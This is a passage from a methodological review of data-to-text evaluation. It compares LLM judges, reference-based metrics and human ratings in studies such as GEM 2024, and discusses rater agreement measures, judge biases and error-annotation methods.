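Agreement on single outputs also varied by category. It was 0.68 for contradictions but only 0.26 for statements that the judges couldn't check against the data. The judges were told not to count omissions. A separate test of coverage used the same two judges but no human ratings.

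Three of the researchers annotated 240 outputs from four systems, each given the same 60 inputs. The table compares their average error counts with GPT-5.1's on the same outputs. The last column gives the correlation across the four systems.

| Domain | Errors per output, people | Errors per output, GPT-5.1 | System-level r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 2.44 | 4.25 | 0.94 |
| Health statistics | 1.46 | 2.02 | 0.90 |
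| Phones | 1.31 | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| Ice hockey | 1.65 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Wikidata | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 reliably reproduces human rankings of the systems. The correlations are encouraging, but none is statistically significant, which with only four systems would require a correlation above 0.95. GPT-5.1 also reported 74% more errors than people did on weather but about half as many on ice hockey. It wasn't consistently stricter or more lenient than people, so its error counts are a poor guide to which domain is harder.

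The annotators disagreed with each other about some categories. Their α for the total number of errors was 0.58 on single outputs and 0.90 on systems, but for misleading statements it was close to zero at both levels. A judge can't be expected to match human annotations in categories where the annotators disagree this much.

### Biases tested in data-to-text and biases assumed from other tasks

Several studies of data-to-text show that some judges report too few additions and others too many. GPT-4 marked fewer uncheckable statements than crowdworkers did, and the judges in Priyanka and colleagues' study caught only one of the twelve outputs that contained additions. On the 240 outputs above, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 25 uncheckable statements and GPT-5.1 marked 80, although Song and colleagues had used GPT-5.1's labels to choose the inputs, which probably raised its count. The open judges on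 E2E reported far too many additions. Evaluators can correct for this bias only after measuring it for the judge and prompt they are using.

The inflated fluency scores for rule-based systems are also direct evidence from data-to-text, though only from one dataset and three older models.

In data-to-text evaluation, self-preference has mostly been assumed rather than tested. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* did not use GPT-4 to generate texts because earlier work on other tasks had found that models favour their own. Its results still allow a rough test of family bias, since GPT-4 judged texts by GPT-3.5. Compared with people, GPT-4 reported 1.03 more errors per output for GPT-3.5, 1.00 more for Zephyr, 0.72 more for Llama 2 and 0.27 more for Mistral. If GPT-4 had favoured its own family, the excess for GPT-3.5 should have been the smallest. It was the largest, although four models are too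 few to rule out such a bias.

Metric interference may well occur in data-to-text, but none of these studies measured its size. Song and colleagues selected their best small model for each domain mainly by GPT-5.1's error counts, then reported GPT-5.1's scores for it. Human raters also ranked the small models first overall, ahead of the much larger model that had produced their training data. But the researchers had chosen many of the inputs for the human check because GPT-5.1 had found errors in the larger model's texts. This put the larger model at a disadvantage, so the human ranking doesn't independently confirm GPT-5.1's scores.

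Efimov-Zhang and colleagues used XQDT's error reports to revise generated texts and scored the results with other metrics. When Llama 3.1 8B made the revisions, chrF++ rose from 69.2 to 69.6 after three rounds, while BLEU hardly changed. They didn't collect human ratings of the revised texts, so the experiment can't show whether XQDT's own score would have risen faster than quality.

The evidence that likelihood metrics favour their own model's wording comes from translation, and the evidence that metrics reward copied text comes from summarisation. The first bias probably also affects data-to-text evaluation, because the formula is the same for any input. But a correct data-to-text output usually has to repeat names and numbers from the input, so a metric that rewards repeated values will often be right. It will still miss errors where the text assigns correct values to the wrong properties,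 such as a match report that swaps the two teams' scores.

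## Data-to-text outputs scored by people, language models and metrics together

When people, LLM judges and automatic metrics score the same outputs, an evaluator can see which agree and look for reasons when one differs. The largest data-to-text evaluation of this kind is the GEM 2024 competition, reported by Sedoc and colleagues. All of its automatic metrics used references, so it doesn't show how reference-free metrics compare with people or LLM judges.

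### The GEM 2024 evaluation

Each input had two to seven triples. Half of the inputs used triples from DBpedia, as WebNLG does, and half used triples that the organisers had newly collected from Wikidata. Each half came in three versions, making six datasets of 180 inputs each. The factual version kept the true data. The counterfactual version swapped names within a category, so that Lady Gaga, for example, was given Barack Obama's birth year. The fictional version used invented names and values, such as a Wonyer Lator born in 4397.

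Eight English systems took part. One team later withdrew and another skipped the Wikidata inputs, so the overall rankings cover six systems. The raters scored 8,280 English texts, including 180 human-written ones from WebNLG.

At least two crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 7 on each of the four criteria, for a total of 62,756 ratings. The four language-model judges were o3-mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, all now old models. A single prompt asked them for all four scores, each with a short justification. Like the crowdworkers' instructions, it warned that omissions and additions have nothing to do with factual truth.

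The table gives average scores over all six datasets, with people first and the average of the four judges second.

| System | How it writes | No-Omissions | No-Additions | Grammaticality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and Mixtral 8x7B | 5.89 / 6.85 | 5.66 / 6.80 | 6.04 / 6.97 | 5.98 / 6.95 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and Mistral 7B | 5.58 / 6.57 | 5.60 / 6.83 | 5.85 / 6.92 | 5.78 / 6.87 |
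| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 5.43 / 6.56 | 5.31 / 6.74 | 5.79 / 6.95 | 5.75 / 6.93 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.57 / 6.78 | 5.24 / 6.73 | 4.44 / 5.88 | 4.60 / 5.85 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B | 4.73 / 6.19 | 4.56 / 6.60 | 5.15 / 6.75 | 5.23 / 6.82 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then paraphrasing by a small T5 model | 4.47 / 5.46 | 4.31 / 5.92 | 5.09 / 6.75 | 5.07 / 6.61 |

### Rank correlations with six systems

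The judges' system rankings had a Spearman correlation with the human rankings of 0.94 for omissions, additions and fluency, and 0.89 for grammaticality. If no scores are tied, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. With six systems, the denominator is 210. If two neighbouring systems swap places, each moves by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Two separate swaps give 0.89. No value between 0.94 and 1 is possible.

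The table shows five swaps. DipInfo-UniTo changes places with RDFpyrealb on omissions, with SaarLST on additions, and with DCU-NLG-PBN on both fluency and grammaticality. The two systems that the judges scored 6.75 on grammaticality also swap. In all five cases, the difference between the two systems' human scores was not statistically significant, so the judges never reversed an order that the human ratings had established in these overall rankings.

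A correlation of 0.94 is unlikely to be due to chance, because only six of the 720 possible orders of six systems correlate that highly. But a judge doesn't need much skill at comparing good systems to reach it. People and judges agreed that OSU CompLing and DCU-NLG-Small were the two least accurate systems, in that order. A judge that placed those two correctly and ordered the other four at random would still average a correlation of 0.71.

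Agreement on single English outputs was much lower, mostly between 0.4 and 0.5 on all four criteria. This is partly because the human raters disagreed with each other, and each judge was compared with one rater at a time. On 80 outputs that the same 18 people rated, their agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.64 for omissions, 0.67 for additions, 0.47 for grammaticality and 0.43 for fluency. If α is treated as the reliability of one rater, even a perfect judge would correlate with that rater at only about √0.64 = 0.80 on omissions and √0.43 = 0.66 on fluency. The judges therefore reached roughly 50–60% of the possible agreement on omissions and 60–75% on fluency.

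The Spanish results look better but rest on only three systems and 3,240 outputs. People and judges ranked the systems identically on three of the four criteria, but two random rankings of three systems would match one time in six. On single outputs, most correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7 for semantic accuracy and between 0.3 and 0.4 for grammaticality and fluency. The correlations for accuracy are probably higher partly because of DCU-NLG-Small. People gave it 4.71 for omissions and the other two systems 5.87 and 6.07, and a correlation over pooled outputs also reflects differences between systems. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the bilingual Spanish raters may have been more careful, or that they may have used language models to do the rating. If they did use language models, their agreement with the judges would mean little.

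### Higher scores and more ties

On average across the six English systems, the judges scored 1.1 points higher than people for omissions, 1.5 for additions and 1.3 for the other two criteria. The judges' scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, which could affect the rankings in a way that leniency alone would not. On grammaticality, the three best systems were 0.25 points apart in people's scores but only 0.05 apart in the judges'.

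Sedoc and colleagues counted how often a system was statistically tied with another in their English rankings, and found 73 ties for people and 89 for the language-model judges. The counts are not independent, because several rankings use the same outputs. The judges also did not always make fewer distinctions than people. On omissions, they rated RDFpyrealb significantly higher than DipInfo-UniTo, while people's scores for the two differed by 0.01.

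The lower human scores aren't necessarily more accurate. A text that states every triple should get a 7 for omissions, even if it is dull. If most of SaarLST's texts were complete, the language-model judges' 6.85 would be more accurate than the human raters' 5.89. We can't tell from the ratings alone, because neither group had to list the missing facts.

### Rule-based text

RDFpyrealb generates text using handwritten grammar rules, without a language model. People and language-model judges both ranked it last on grammaticality and fluency, but they disagreed about semantic accuracy. The GEM results therefore did not replicate Huidrom and Belz's finding that judges rated stiff rule-based text as highly as the best neural text.

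People and language-model judges disagreed about RDFpyrealb mainly on the Wikidata inputs. On the DBpedia inputs, both put it in the top group for omissions. On Wikidata, people scored it 5.42, significantly below DipInfo-UniTo at 5.69, while the judges scored it 6.74, significantly above DipInfo-UniTo at 6.60. The overall ranking doesn't show this contradiction because it averages the two halves.

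Sedoc and colleagues suggest that awkward sentences lowered people's accuracy scores. The scores of the most fluent system support this. People and judges both rated DCU-ADAPT-modPB, which used GPT-4 and took part only on the DBpedia inputs, the most fluent. The judges gave it 6.16 for omissions, almost the same as OSU CompLing's 6.18, but people gave it 5.33 and OSU CompLing 4.77. If the judges were right that the two systems left out about the same amount, people's omission scores favoured the more fluent system.

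But awkward wording can also make a text less accurate. In the sample prompt that Sedoc and colleagues print, a text about Marcus Aurelius states that he "plays in Roman emperor", whereas in the input he held this position. A rater who looks only for the words "Roman emperor" will find the fact, but a stricter one could reasonably count it as missing. The same text also describes him as supervising a man whose student he was. Human raters scored RDFpyrealb's grammaticality at 4.69 on DBpedia but 4.18 on Wikidata, so unclear sentences may have led raters to count some of its facts as missing there.

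The result also depends on the judge. This is how far each one put RDFpyrealb ahead of DipInfo-UniTo on omissions, over all six datasets:

| Judge | Lead on No-Omissions | RDFpyrealb's grammaticality |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.38 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B) | 0.32 | 5.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 | 6.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 6.18 |

With GPT-4o mini as the only judge, the two systems would have been nearly tied, as they were in the human ratings. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave RDFpyrealb its largest leads and also its lowest grammaticality scores. They apparently separated accuracy from grammaticality better than the other judges. That makes their accuracy scores more credible, but only a count of the missing triples could confirm them.

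In a smaller disagreement, on the Wikidata inputs, people rated DipInfo-UniTo significantly more grammatical and fluent than DCU-NLG-PBN, but the judges significantly preferred DCU-NLG-PBN. Sedoc and colleagues think DCU-NLG-PBN's texts may resemble texts the judges had already seen. Self-preference is not an obvious cause, because both systems use Mistral 7B and none of the judges is a Mistral model. The judges' scores for the two systems differed by only 0.08 and 0.10 points and were close to the maximum of 7, where a few imperfect texts can decide the order.

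### Human-written texts

For the 180 factual DBpedia inputs, the raters also scored one human-written WebNLG text per input. The table gives the human-written texts' scores and their rank among eight sources.

| Criterion | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| No-Omissions | 5.14 (6th) | 6.67 (3rd) |
| No-Additions | 5.05 (6th) | 6.67 (7th) |
| Grammaticality | 5.43 (7th) | 6.77 (7th) |
| Fluency | 5.41 (7th) | 6.75 (7th) |

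In the WebNLG competitions of 2017, 2020 and 2023, human-written texts had ranked in the first or occasionally the second group. Sedoc and colleagues offer two reasons for the fall. The WebNLG writers worked under constraints meant to keep their texts accurate, which may have made the texts less natural. Raters may also compare texts with the best ones they now see, so a score of 5 in 2024 may not mean the same as a 5 in 2017.

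People scored the human texts below RDFpyrealb's on omissions, at 5.14 against 5.74. Neither reason fully explains this, since RDFpyrealb's texts were even less fluent. Some of the human texts may leave out facts. The judges also scored the human texts lower than RDFpyrealb's on omissions, though by only 0.19 points.

Sedoc and colleagues write that the judges ranked human texts higher than people did, and link this to the effect of fluency on human raters. In the table, this is true only for omissions. On additions, the judges ranked the human texts one place lower than people did, although a fluency effect should have worked the same way for both criteria. Memory is also a poor explanation. The judges may have seen these texts in training, since they had been public for years, but recognition would probably have raised all four scores, not just one.

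### Reference-based metrics

The competition's automatic metrics were BLEU, METEOR, chrF++ and BERTScore. The language-model judges' system rankings agreed with people's more closely than the metrics' did. METEOR and chrF++ correlated significantly with human ratings of grammaticality and fluency. BLEU also correlated more strongly with these two qualities than with semantic accuracy.

Sedoc and colleagues were surprised that judges and metrics agreed much less with each other than either did with people. But this can easily happen when two methods match different parts of the human ratings. If a judge's ranking correlates with people's at a and a metric's at b, the correlation between judge and metric can be as low as

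a × b − √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

With a at 0.94 and b at 0.77, the minimum is about 0.5. RDFpyrealb is an example of how such a gap could arise. The language-model judges rated it highly for accuracy, but its unusual wording would lower its overlap with a reference and may also have lowered people's accuracy scores. If so, the metrics agreed with people partly because of an error in the human ratings.

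The metrics were also not fully independent of one another. BLEU and BERTScore ranked the six English systems identically, although BERTScore is meant to compare meaning and not just words. BERTScore showed no positive correlation with human ratings of semantic accuracy. On the Wikidata inputs, however, the word-overlap metrics correlated significantly with all the human scores, while BERTScore did not correlate significantly with any. With six systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.83 to be significant by the usual test, and the next possible value below that is 0.77. One system moving by one place can therefore determine whether a metric appears to work.

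### Counterfactual inputs

Almost all the systems had unexpectedly high metric scores on the counterfactual Wikidata inputs, but people generally gave lower scores on these inputs than on the factual Wikidata ones. For example, SaarLST's human score for additions fell from 6.15 to 5.53, and OSU CompLing's human score for grammaticality fell from 5.49 to 4.93. The language-model judges' scores for the same two fell only from 6.89 to 6.79 and from 6.76 to 6.68.

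Sedoc and colleagues suspect that the references for one or both of these datasets have quality problems. They also suggest that people find it hard to write and rate texts that contradict what they know. Both could be true. A writer who has to describe false facts may stay close to the wording of the triples. The references would then share more words with the systems' outputs, which would raise metric scores even if the outputs were no better. Comparing how much each set of references copies from its triples would test this.

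People may also have given lower scores because false statements look like mistakes. RDFpyrealb provides a partial check, since its rules do not depend on whether a fact is true. People rated its grammaticality 4.10 on average for factual Wikidata inputs and 4.11 for counterfactual ones, and on DBpedia the counterfactual average was slightly higher than the factual one. If false content alone lowered grammaticality scores, RDFpyrealb's score should have fallen too. More likely, the language-model systems wrote somewhat worse when the data contradicted their training, and the language-model judges' scores, which were already near 7, barely reflected the decline.

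In Spanish, people also gave lower scores for grammaticality and fluency on counterfactual data, while the judges' scores again barely changed. Sedoc and colleagues don't explain this. None of the three Spanish systems was purely rule-based, so the same check isn't possible.

### One model as guide, judge and competitor

In GEM, the judges had no part in building the systems. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek used Llama 3.3 70B in three roles. Language models wrote a rule-based generator in Python, working only from triples, without references:

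1. One model wrote test inputs, and another designed the program.
2. A third wrote the program's functions one by one.
3. The program ran on the tests, and Llama 3.3 decided whether each text was a correct description of its triples.
4. If texts failed, a further model decided whether to repair single functions or redesign the program, and the cycle began again.

GPT-4.1 wrote the program whose results are shown here, and the finished program runs without a language model. Llama 3.3 judged the program's texts and was also one of its two competitors, prompted to write texts directly. The other competitor was BART, a smaller model fine-tuned on WebNLG's human texts. Six experts answered yes/no questions about each system's outputs for the same 100 inputs, with an average agreement of κ = 0.83. The table compares their results with those of the judge and two reference-based metrics on the full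 WebNLG test set.

| Measure | BART | Llama 3.3 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | **0.435** | 0.362 | 0.393 |
| BLEURT | 0.128 | 0.106 | **0.184** |
| Ungrammatical, judge | 30.8% | **24.8%** | 26.6% |
| Disfluent, experts | 20% | 22% | **19%** |
| Omissions, judge | 52.6% | **8.0%** | 11.1% |
| Omissions, experts | 25% | **6%** | **6%** |
| Additions, judge | 51.0% | 4.4% | **2.9%** |
| Major hallucinations, experts | 40% | 5% | **0%** |
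| Minor hallucinations, experts | 22% | 7% | **0%** |

The judge rated 75.2% of Llama's texts and 73.4% of the program's as grammatical, while the experts found slightly more disfluencies in Llama's. This is weak evidence of a disagreement, because a gap of 3 texts in 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 14 percentage points. The criteria also differed, since the experts counted hard-to-read text as disfluent and the judge was told to consider only grammar.

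The judge and the experts also differed slightly on omissions, with the judge reporting more for the program than for Llama and the experts finding 6% for both. They agreed that the program made fewer additions. The judge's 2.9% for the program doesn't conflict with the experts' zero, because a system with no errors in 100 texts could still have a true error rate of up to 3.6%.

The judge may have favoured Llama on grammar and omissions because of a bias towards its own text. But the program had an advantage from metric interference, since the same model had approved the program's texts during development. The two biases would work in opposite directions, so the small differences in the table can't show whether either was present.

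The large differences are more informative. The experts found major hallucinations (facts that the data don't support) in 40% of BART's texts, and the judge also rated BART by far the least accurate. But BART scored highest on both BLEU and BERTScore. It was trained on WebNLG's human texts, so its wording probably resembled the references even when its facts were wrong.

The judge's exact error rates are less reliable. It reported twice as many omissions for BART as the experts did, perhaps because a judge may count a wrong value as both an addition and an omission. The prompts for omissions and additions also contained a stray instruction to identify only fluency errors, followed by one to ignore fluency. Llama 3.3 evidently still checked for factual errors, but the contradiction may have affected its scores.

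### Results without an expert check

The experts saw only WebNLG outputs, where the judge's preference for Llama's grammar was smallest. These are the judge's results for three datasets from the GEM competition, with Llama's first and the program's second:

| Dataset | Grammatical | With additions | With omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 98.4% / 73.0% | 2.7% / 3.4% | 7.6% / 10.8% |
| Counterfactual | 81.8% / 51.7% | 20.9% / 6.9% | 8.0% / 12.8% |
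| Fictional | 93.7% / 73.8% | 1.8% / 3.6% | 9.6% / 9.8% |

A lead of 20 to 30 percentage points in grammaticality is too large to be sampling error, and it may be real. For example, the program sometimes crashed on GEM's date formats, which had not happened on WebNLG. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how much of the lead reflects better grammar and how much reflects a bias towards Llama's style.

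The drop in the program's grammaticality score on counterfactual data is suspicious, because the program does not check whether a fact is true, and swapping one person's name for another's should rarely make a sentence ungrammatical. The judge may have marked false statements as ungrammatical. The four GEM judges did not make this mistake with RDFpyrealb, whose grammaticality score on the DBpedia inputs was 6.13 for factual data and 6.04 for counterfactual.

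False content may also have affected the judge's reports of additions, but it can't easily explain all of the increase for Llama. From factual to counterfactual data, the share of texts in which the judge reported additions rose by 3.5 percentage points for the program and by 18.2 for Llama. If the judge's confusion affected both systems equally, most of Llama's increase reflects real additions in its texts, perhaps because Llama wrote what it had learned in training instead of what the triples stated.

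A different problem appeared on OpenDialKG, a set of dialogues whose references are people's casual replies. BART reproduced these replies almost exactly, with a BLEU score of 0.94, yet the judge rated only 50% of its texts as grammatical. The human replies would presumably have scored about as badly with the judge. BART's casual style raised its BLEU score because it matched the references, but lowered its grammaticality score. Which score is more useful depends on whether the user wants casual replies or standard written English.

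### The earlier rule-based study

An earlier study by the same group allows a partial comparison. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) had Llama 3 70B write a short Python rule for each kind of WebNLG example, this time with access to the reference text. They again compared the rules with fine-tuned BART and the same Llama model prompted directly. Five experts checked the outputs for 75 inputs without knowing which system had written them.

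| Measure | BART | Llama 3 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | **53.3** | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| METEOR | **0.716** | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Disfluencies | 16% | 19% | **13%** |
| Omissions | 19% | **7%** | 8% |
| Major hallucinations | 33% | **7%** | 13% |

The experts again found more disfluencies in Llama's texts than in the rule-based ones. Across the two studies, about 36 of Llama's 175 texts and 29 of the 175 rule-based texts were disfluent, a difference still well within sampling error. This second study had no LLM judge, so it can't show whether one would have reversed the order.

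The reference-based metrics failed here too. BART came first on BLEU, METEOR and BLEURT, though the experts found major hallucinations in a third of its texts. The rule-based system scored higher than Llama on BLEU but lower on METEOR. The experts found more major hallucinations in the rule-based system's texts than in Llama's, possibly because Llama had written extra rules for that system from reference texts, some of which it had invented.

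### Comparisons that include other reference-free metrics

None of these three evaluations used a reference-free metric other than an LLM judge. Two 2026 studies did, though one used only a likelihood score from an LLM.

| Study | LLM judges | Reference-based metrics | Other reference-free metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedoc and colleagues | 4 | 4 | None |
| Lango and Dušek | 1 | 4 | None |
| Warczyński and colleagues | None | 3 | None |
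| Priyanka and colleagues | 2 | 8 | GPTScore |
| Efimov-Zhang and colleagues | Several prompted models | None in the comparison with people | Data-QuestEval, entailment, FactSpotter, multilingual metric, XQDT |

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues therefore most directly compare LLM judges with other reference-free metrics. GPT-5.1 and the older metrics agreed with people about equally well on the 2020 WebNLG ratings (correlations near 0.64), but they may make different mistakes. If two scores each correlate at 0.64 with human ratings and their errors are unrelated, they correlate at only 0.64² = 0.41 with each other, and their average correlates at 0.64 × √(2 / 1.41) = 0.76 with human ratings. An entailment metric that needs little compute could therefore be useful alongside a judge even if it is no more accurate, provided that their errors differ.

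Priyanka and colleagues found limited correlation between LLM judges and reference-based metrics, as in GEM, and the disagreement depended on the type of system. The fine-tuned T5-large led on BLEU, with 58.6 against 51.9 for GPT-5 mini on one benchmark, but the two were almost level on BLEURT, at 0.820 and 0.814. The LLM judges preferred the prompted models and reported fewer omissions and contradictions in their texts, especially for larger inputs.

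The human check showed that neither ranking was complete. People found faithfulness problems in a similar share of T5-large's and Nemotron-3-Ultra's outputs, but T5-large mostly omitted facts or corrupted names, while Nemotron added plausible details. The judges caught nearly all the omissions but almost none of the additions, so they counted most of T5-large's errors and missed most of Nemotron's. The judges' finding that prompted models omit less is credible, but the higher faithfulness scores they gave those models partly reflect the errors they missed.

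## How reliable the human ratings are

Priyanka and colleagues knew that their judges had missed additions because a person had compared every text with its triples. In most human evaluations, a rater only reads the text and picks a number, and the researchers treat the average as the truth. But raters make random errors and share biases, so a metric that disagrees with them may be right.

### Agreement between raters

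Researchers usually check human ratings by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely people who rate the same texts match each other. Krippendorff's α corrects this for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement between raters on the same text, and D_e is the disagreement we would expect if we shuffled the ratings among the texts at random. If raters disagree more than they would by chance, α is negative.

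In both invented cases below, two raters check ten texts for omissions, and each reports one omission that the other doesn't. AC1 is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

| Case | Both report an omission | Neither does | They disagree | Raw agreement | α | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are rare | 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Omissions are common | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

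In the first case, 2 of the 20 answers are "omission", so two answers drawn at random differ with a probability of 2 × 2 × 18 / (20 × 19) = 0.189. The raters differed on 20% of the texts, so α = 1 − 0.2 / 0.189 = −0.06. The negative α reflects the raters' failure to agree on any omission. Chance agreement is estimated to be much lower under AC1 when one answer dominates, so the same ratings have an AC1 of 0.76. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the researchers name the measure and report how common each answer was.

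α also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. For rating scales, it can count the squared difference between scores, so that a 6 and a 7 disagree far less than a 1 and a 7.

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. For example, two raters who know that Chopin was a composer may both give "The composer Chopin was born in Poland in 1810" full marks for No-Additions, without noticing that the source doesn't mention his profession. Careful raters can also disagree, because their tastes differ or because the texts are so similar in quality that the differences between scores are mostly noise.

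### What untrained raters notice

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had 780 crowdworkers read five passages each and guess whether a person or a machine had written each one. The passages were stories, news articles and recipes, cut off shortly after 100 words. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The crowdworkers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3.

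Both models are now very old. Failing to identify an author also doesn't make someone a bad judge of quality, since GPT-3's passages may have been as good as the human ones. The reasons people gave are more worrying. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 test, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and only 25% concerned meaning. Some people took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, and others as a sign of a machine. A rater who looks mainly at form can't tell the three Chopin sentences apart.

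Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training, of which practice on three examples with explanations worked best. It raised accuracy to 55% and doubled the share of raters' reasons that concerned meaning, but the improvement in accuracy wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Higher agreement didn't mean higher accuracy. The highest agreement in the study (α = 0.11) was among people who had read extra instructions before judging stories, and they were right half the time. Those who had practised on examples agreed less (α = 0.06) but were right 57% of the time.

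### Confident wording and first impressions

Raters can also miss errors when asked to look for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer in a cautious or an assertive style, or gave them no instruction about style. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked whether each response contained a factual error, following guidelines that asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a subset of the responses themselves.

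| Style | Responses with factual errors, crowdworkers | Responses with factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers put the three styles in the opposite order. If these had been three systems, the crowdworkers would have rated the least accurate one as the most accurate. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they probably made fewer claims that could be wrong.

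The researchers checked 300 responses in five styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), or about 60 per style, so each style's percentage could easily be ten points off. They also concede that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased. The true order of the styles is therefore uncertain, but these problems are too small to explain a gap of 22 points on assertive text.

In an earlier experiment with different responses, Hosking and colleagues measured an AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors, which they call good agreement. But crowdworkers reported such errors in only 4–8% of the responses, so most of the agreement may have come from responses in which nobody reported any, as in the first row of the table on omissions.

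That experiment also showed that one fault can affect the ratings of other qualities. The researchers included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge factual errors regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these responses as factually wrong more often. They apparently let a bad overall impression affect their ratings of other qualities, much as GEM's raters seem to have given fluent systems higher scores for accuracy.

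Factual errors are even harder to see in a single overall score. When a separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5, refusals to answer lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

What raters are told about a system beforehand also affects their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six language models to work with and described it as better than it was, worse than it was, or accurately. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, and the description had no significant effect on it. Participants rated a whole system after a conversation,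 so the effect on ratings of single texts may be smaller, but hiding system names from raters is an easy precaution.

### Marking errors instead of giving scores

In the blog post *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Reiter (2023) argues against asking crowdworkers to rate accuracy on a scale. Reiter thinks the method works badly, and a score of 4 doesn't show what is wrong with the text or how serious it is. Reiter's alternative is to have people who know the subject mark every error.

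Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, set out how to do this for basketball reports that neural systems had written from game statistics:

1. Candidates annotate a text whose errors the researchers already know. Those who find at least 70% of them qualify.
2. Three qualified annotators read each report, look up the facts, and mark each error with a category and a correction. The categories are wrong name, wrong number, wrong word, misleading context, not checkable, and other.
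3. A researcher merges the three versions and keeps the errors that most annotators found.

The three annotators found 418 errors in 21 reports, about 20 per report. In 237 cases, all three marked the error and gave it the same category. In 117 cases, one annotator marked nothing, usually because they had overlooked a real error. Agreement on the categories was high (Fleiss' κ = 0.79, a version of κ for more than two raters), but the researchers calculated it after correcting annotations that broke the guidelines.

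Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), whose journal article Reiter's post summarises, tested the method on 90 reports. They showed four people the 796 errors on the merged list that the annotators hadn't marked identically. At least three of the four people confirmed the error in 95% of cases. Three of the four had made the original annotations, so the check wasn't fully independent.

The table shows what share of the verified errors different combinations of annotators had found.

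| Whose marks count | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 82–87% |
| Either of two annotators | 96–98% |
| At least two of three | 90% |
| All three | 61% |

These figures are somewhat too high because they don't count errors that everyone missed. In a better test, the researchers planted 355 errors in 40 reports by human journalists. At least two of the three annotators found 94% of them, though most were simple, such as a changed name or number. The annotators also found 63 errors that the journalists had made themselves, about 1.6 per report. For example, one journalist wrote that a player was on court for 43 minutes instead of 34.

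The results also count against majority voting. Between 92% and 98% of each annotator's marks were correct, so an error that only one person marks is usually real. It's better to collect all the marks and recheck the disputed ones. Ordinary ratings can't be rechecked this way. If three people score a text 7, 7 and 4 for omissions, the average is 6. But if the third person can name the missing fact, the two 7s are wrong.

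The method costs about $30 for a 300-word report, and it doesn't cover omissions, since no short report can include all of a game's statistics. It also counts a statement as an error only if it is false in the real world. By that rule, "The composer Chopin" is fine, but text that accurately reports an altered birth year for Lady Gaga contains an error. Thomson and colleagues argue for the rule on the grounds that readers want true statements and that a good report draws inferences that go beyond its data. The rule makes sense for sports reports, but for triples, especially altered ones, annotators have to compare the text with the input instead.

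Software can reduce the cost of annotation. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) reports on a competition to reproduce the annotators' list of errors more cheaply. One person working from passages that software had highlighted as suspicious found 84% of the errors, and 88% of that person's marks were correct. The best fully automatic method of the time found 69% of the errors, and 76% of its marks were correct. No automatic method found any of the misleading-context errors.

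### Experts, crowdworkers and chatbots

Thomson and Reiter found crowdworkers who marked errors much as the researchers did, although Hosking and colleagues' results seem to show that experts are better than crowdworkers. Eighteen people took Thomson and Reiter's qualifying test. Ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but did no further work. The three who remained played or watched basketball regularly and earned about $20 an hour. Their skill and having to point to each error probably mattered more than whether they were called experts. For medical reports, however, Thomson and Reiter recommend hiring specialists.

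A newer risk is that crowdworkers use a language model to produce their ratings, as Sedoc and colleagues suspected some of GEM's Spanish raters of doing. Morabito and colleagues put buttons on their pages that only automated software could detect, and they read every conversation log. They replaced ten participants, six for ignoring the tasks and four for doing too little. Such checks may catch a program that operates the page, but they can't catch someone who pastes a text into a chatbot and copies its score. Cheating is easier to detect when raters have to mark the exact words that are wrong, because a researcher can check the answer.

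### Comparing a judge with people who disagree

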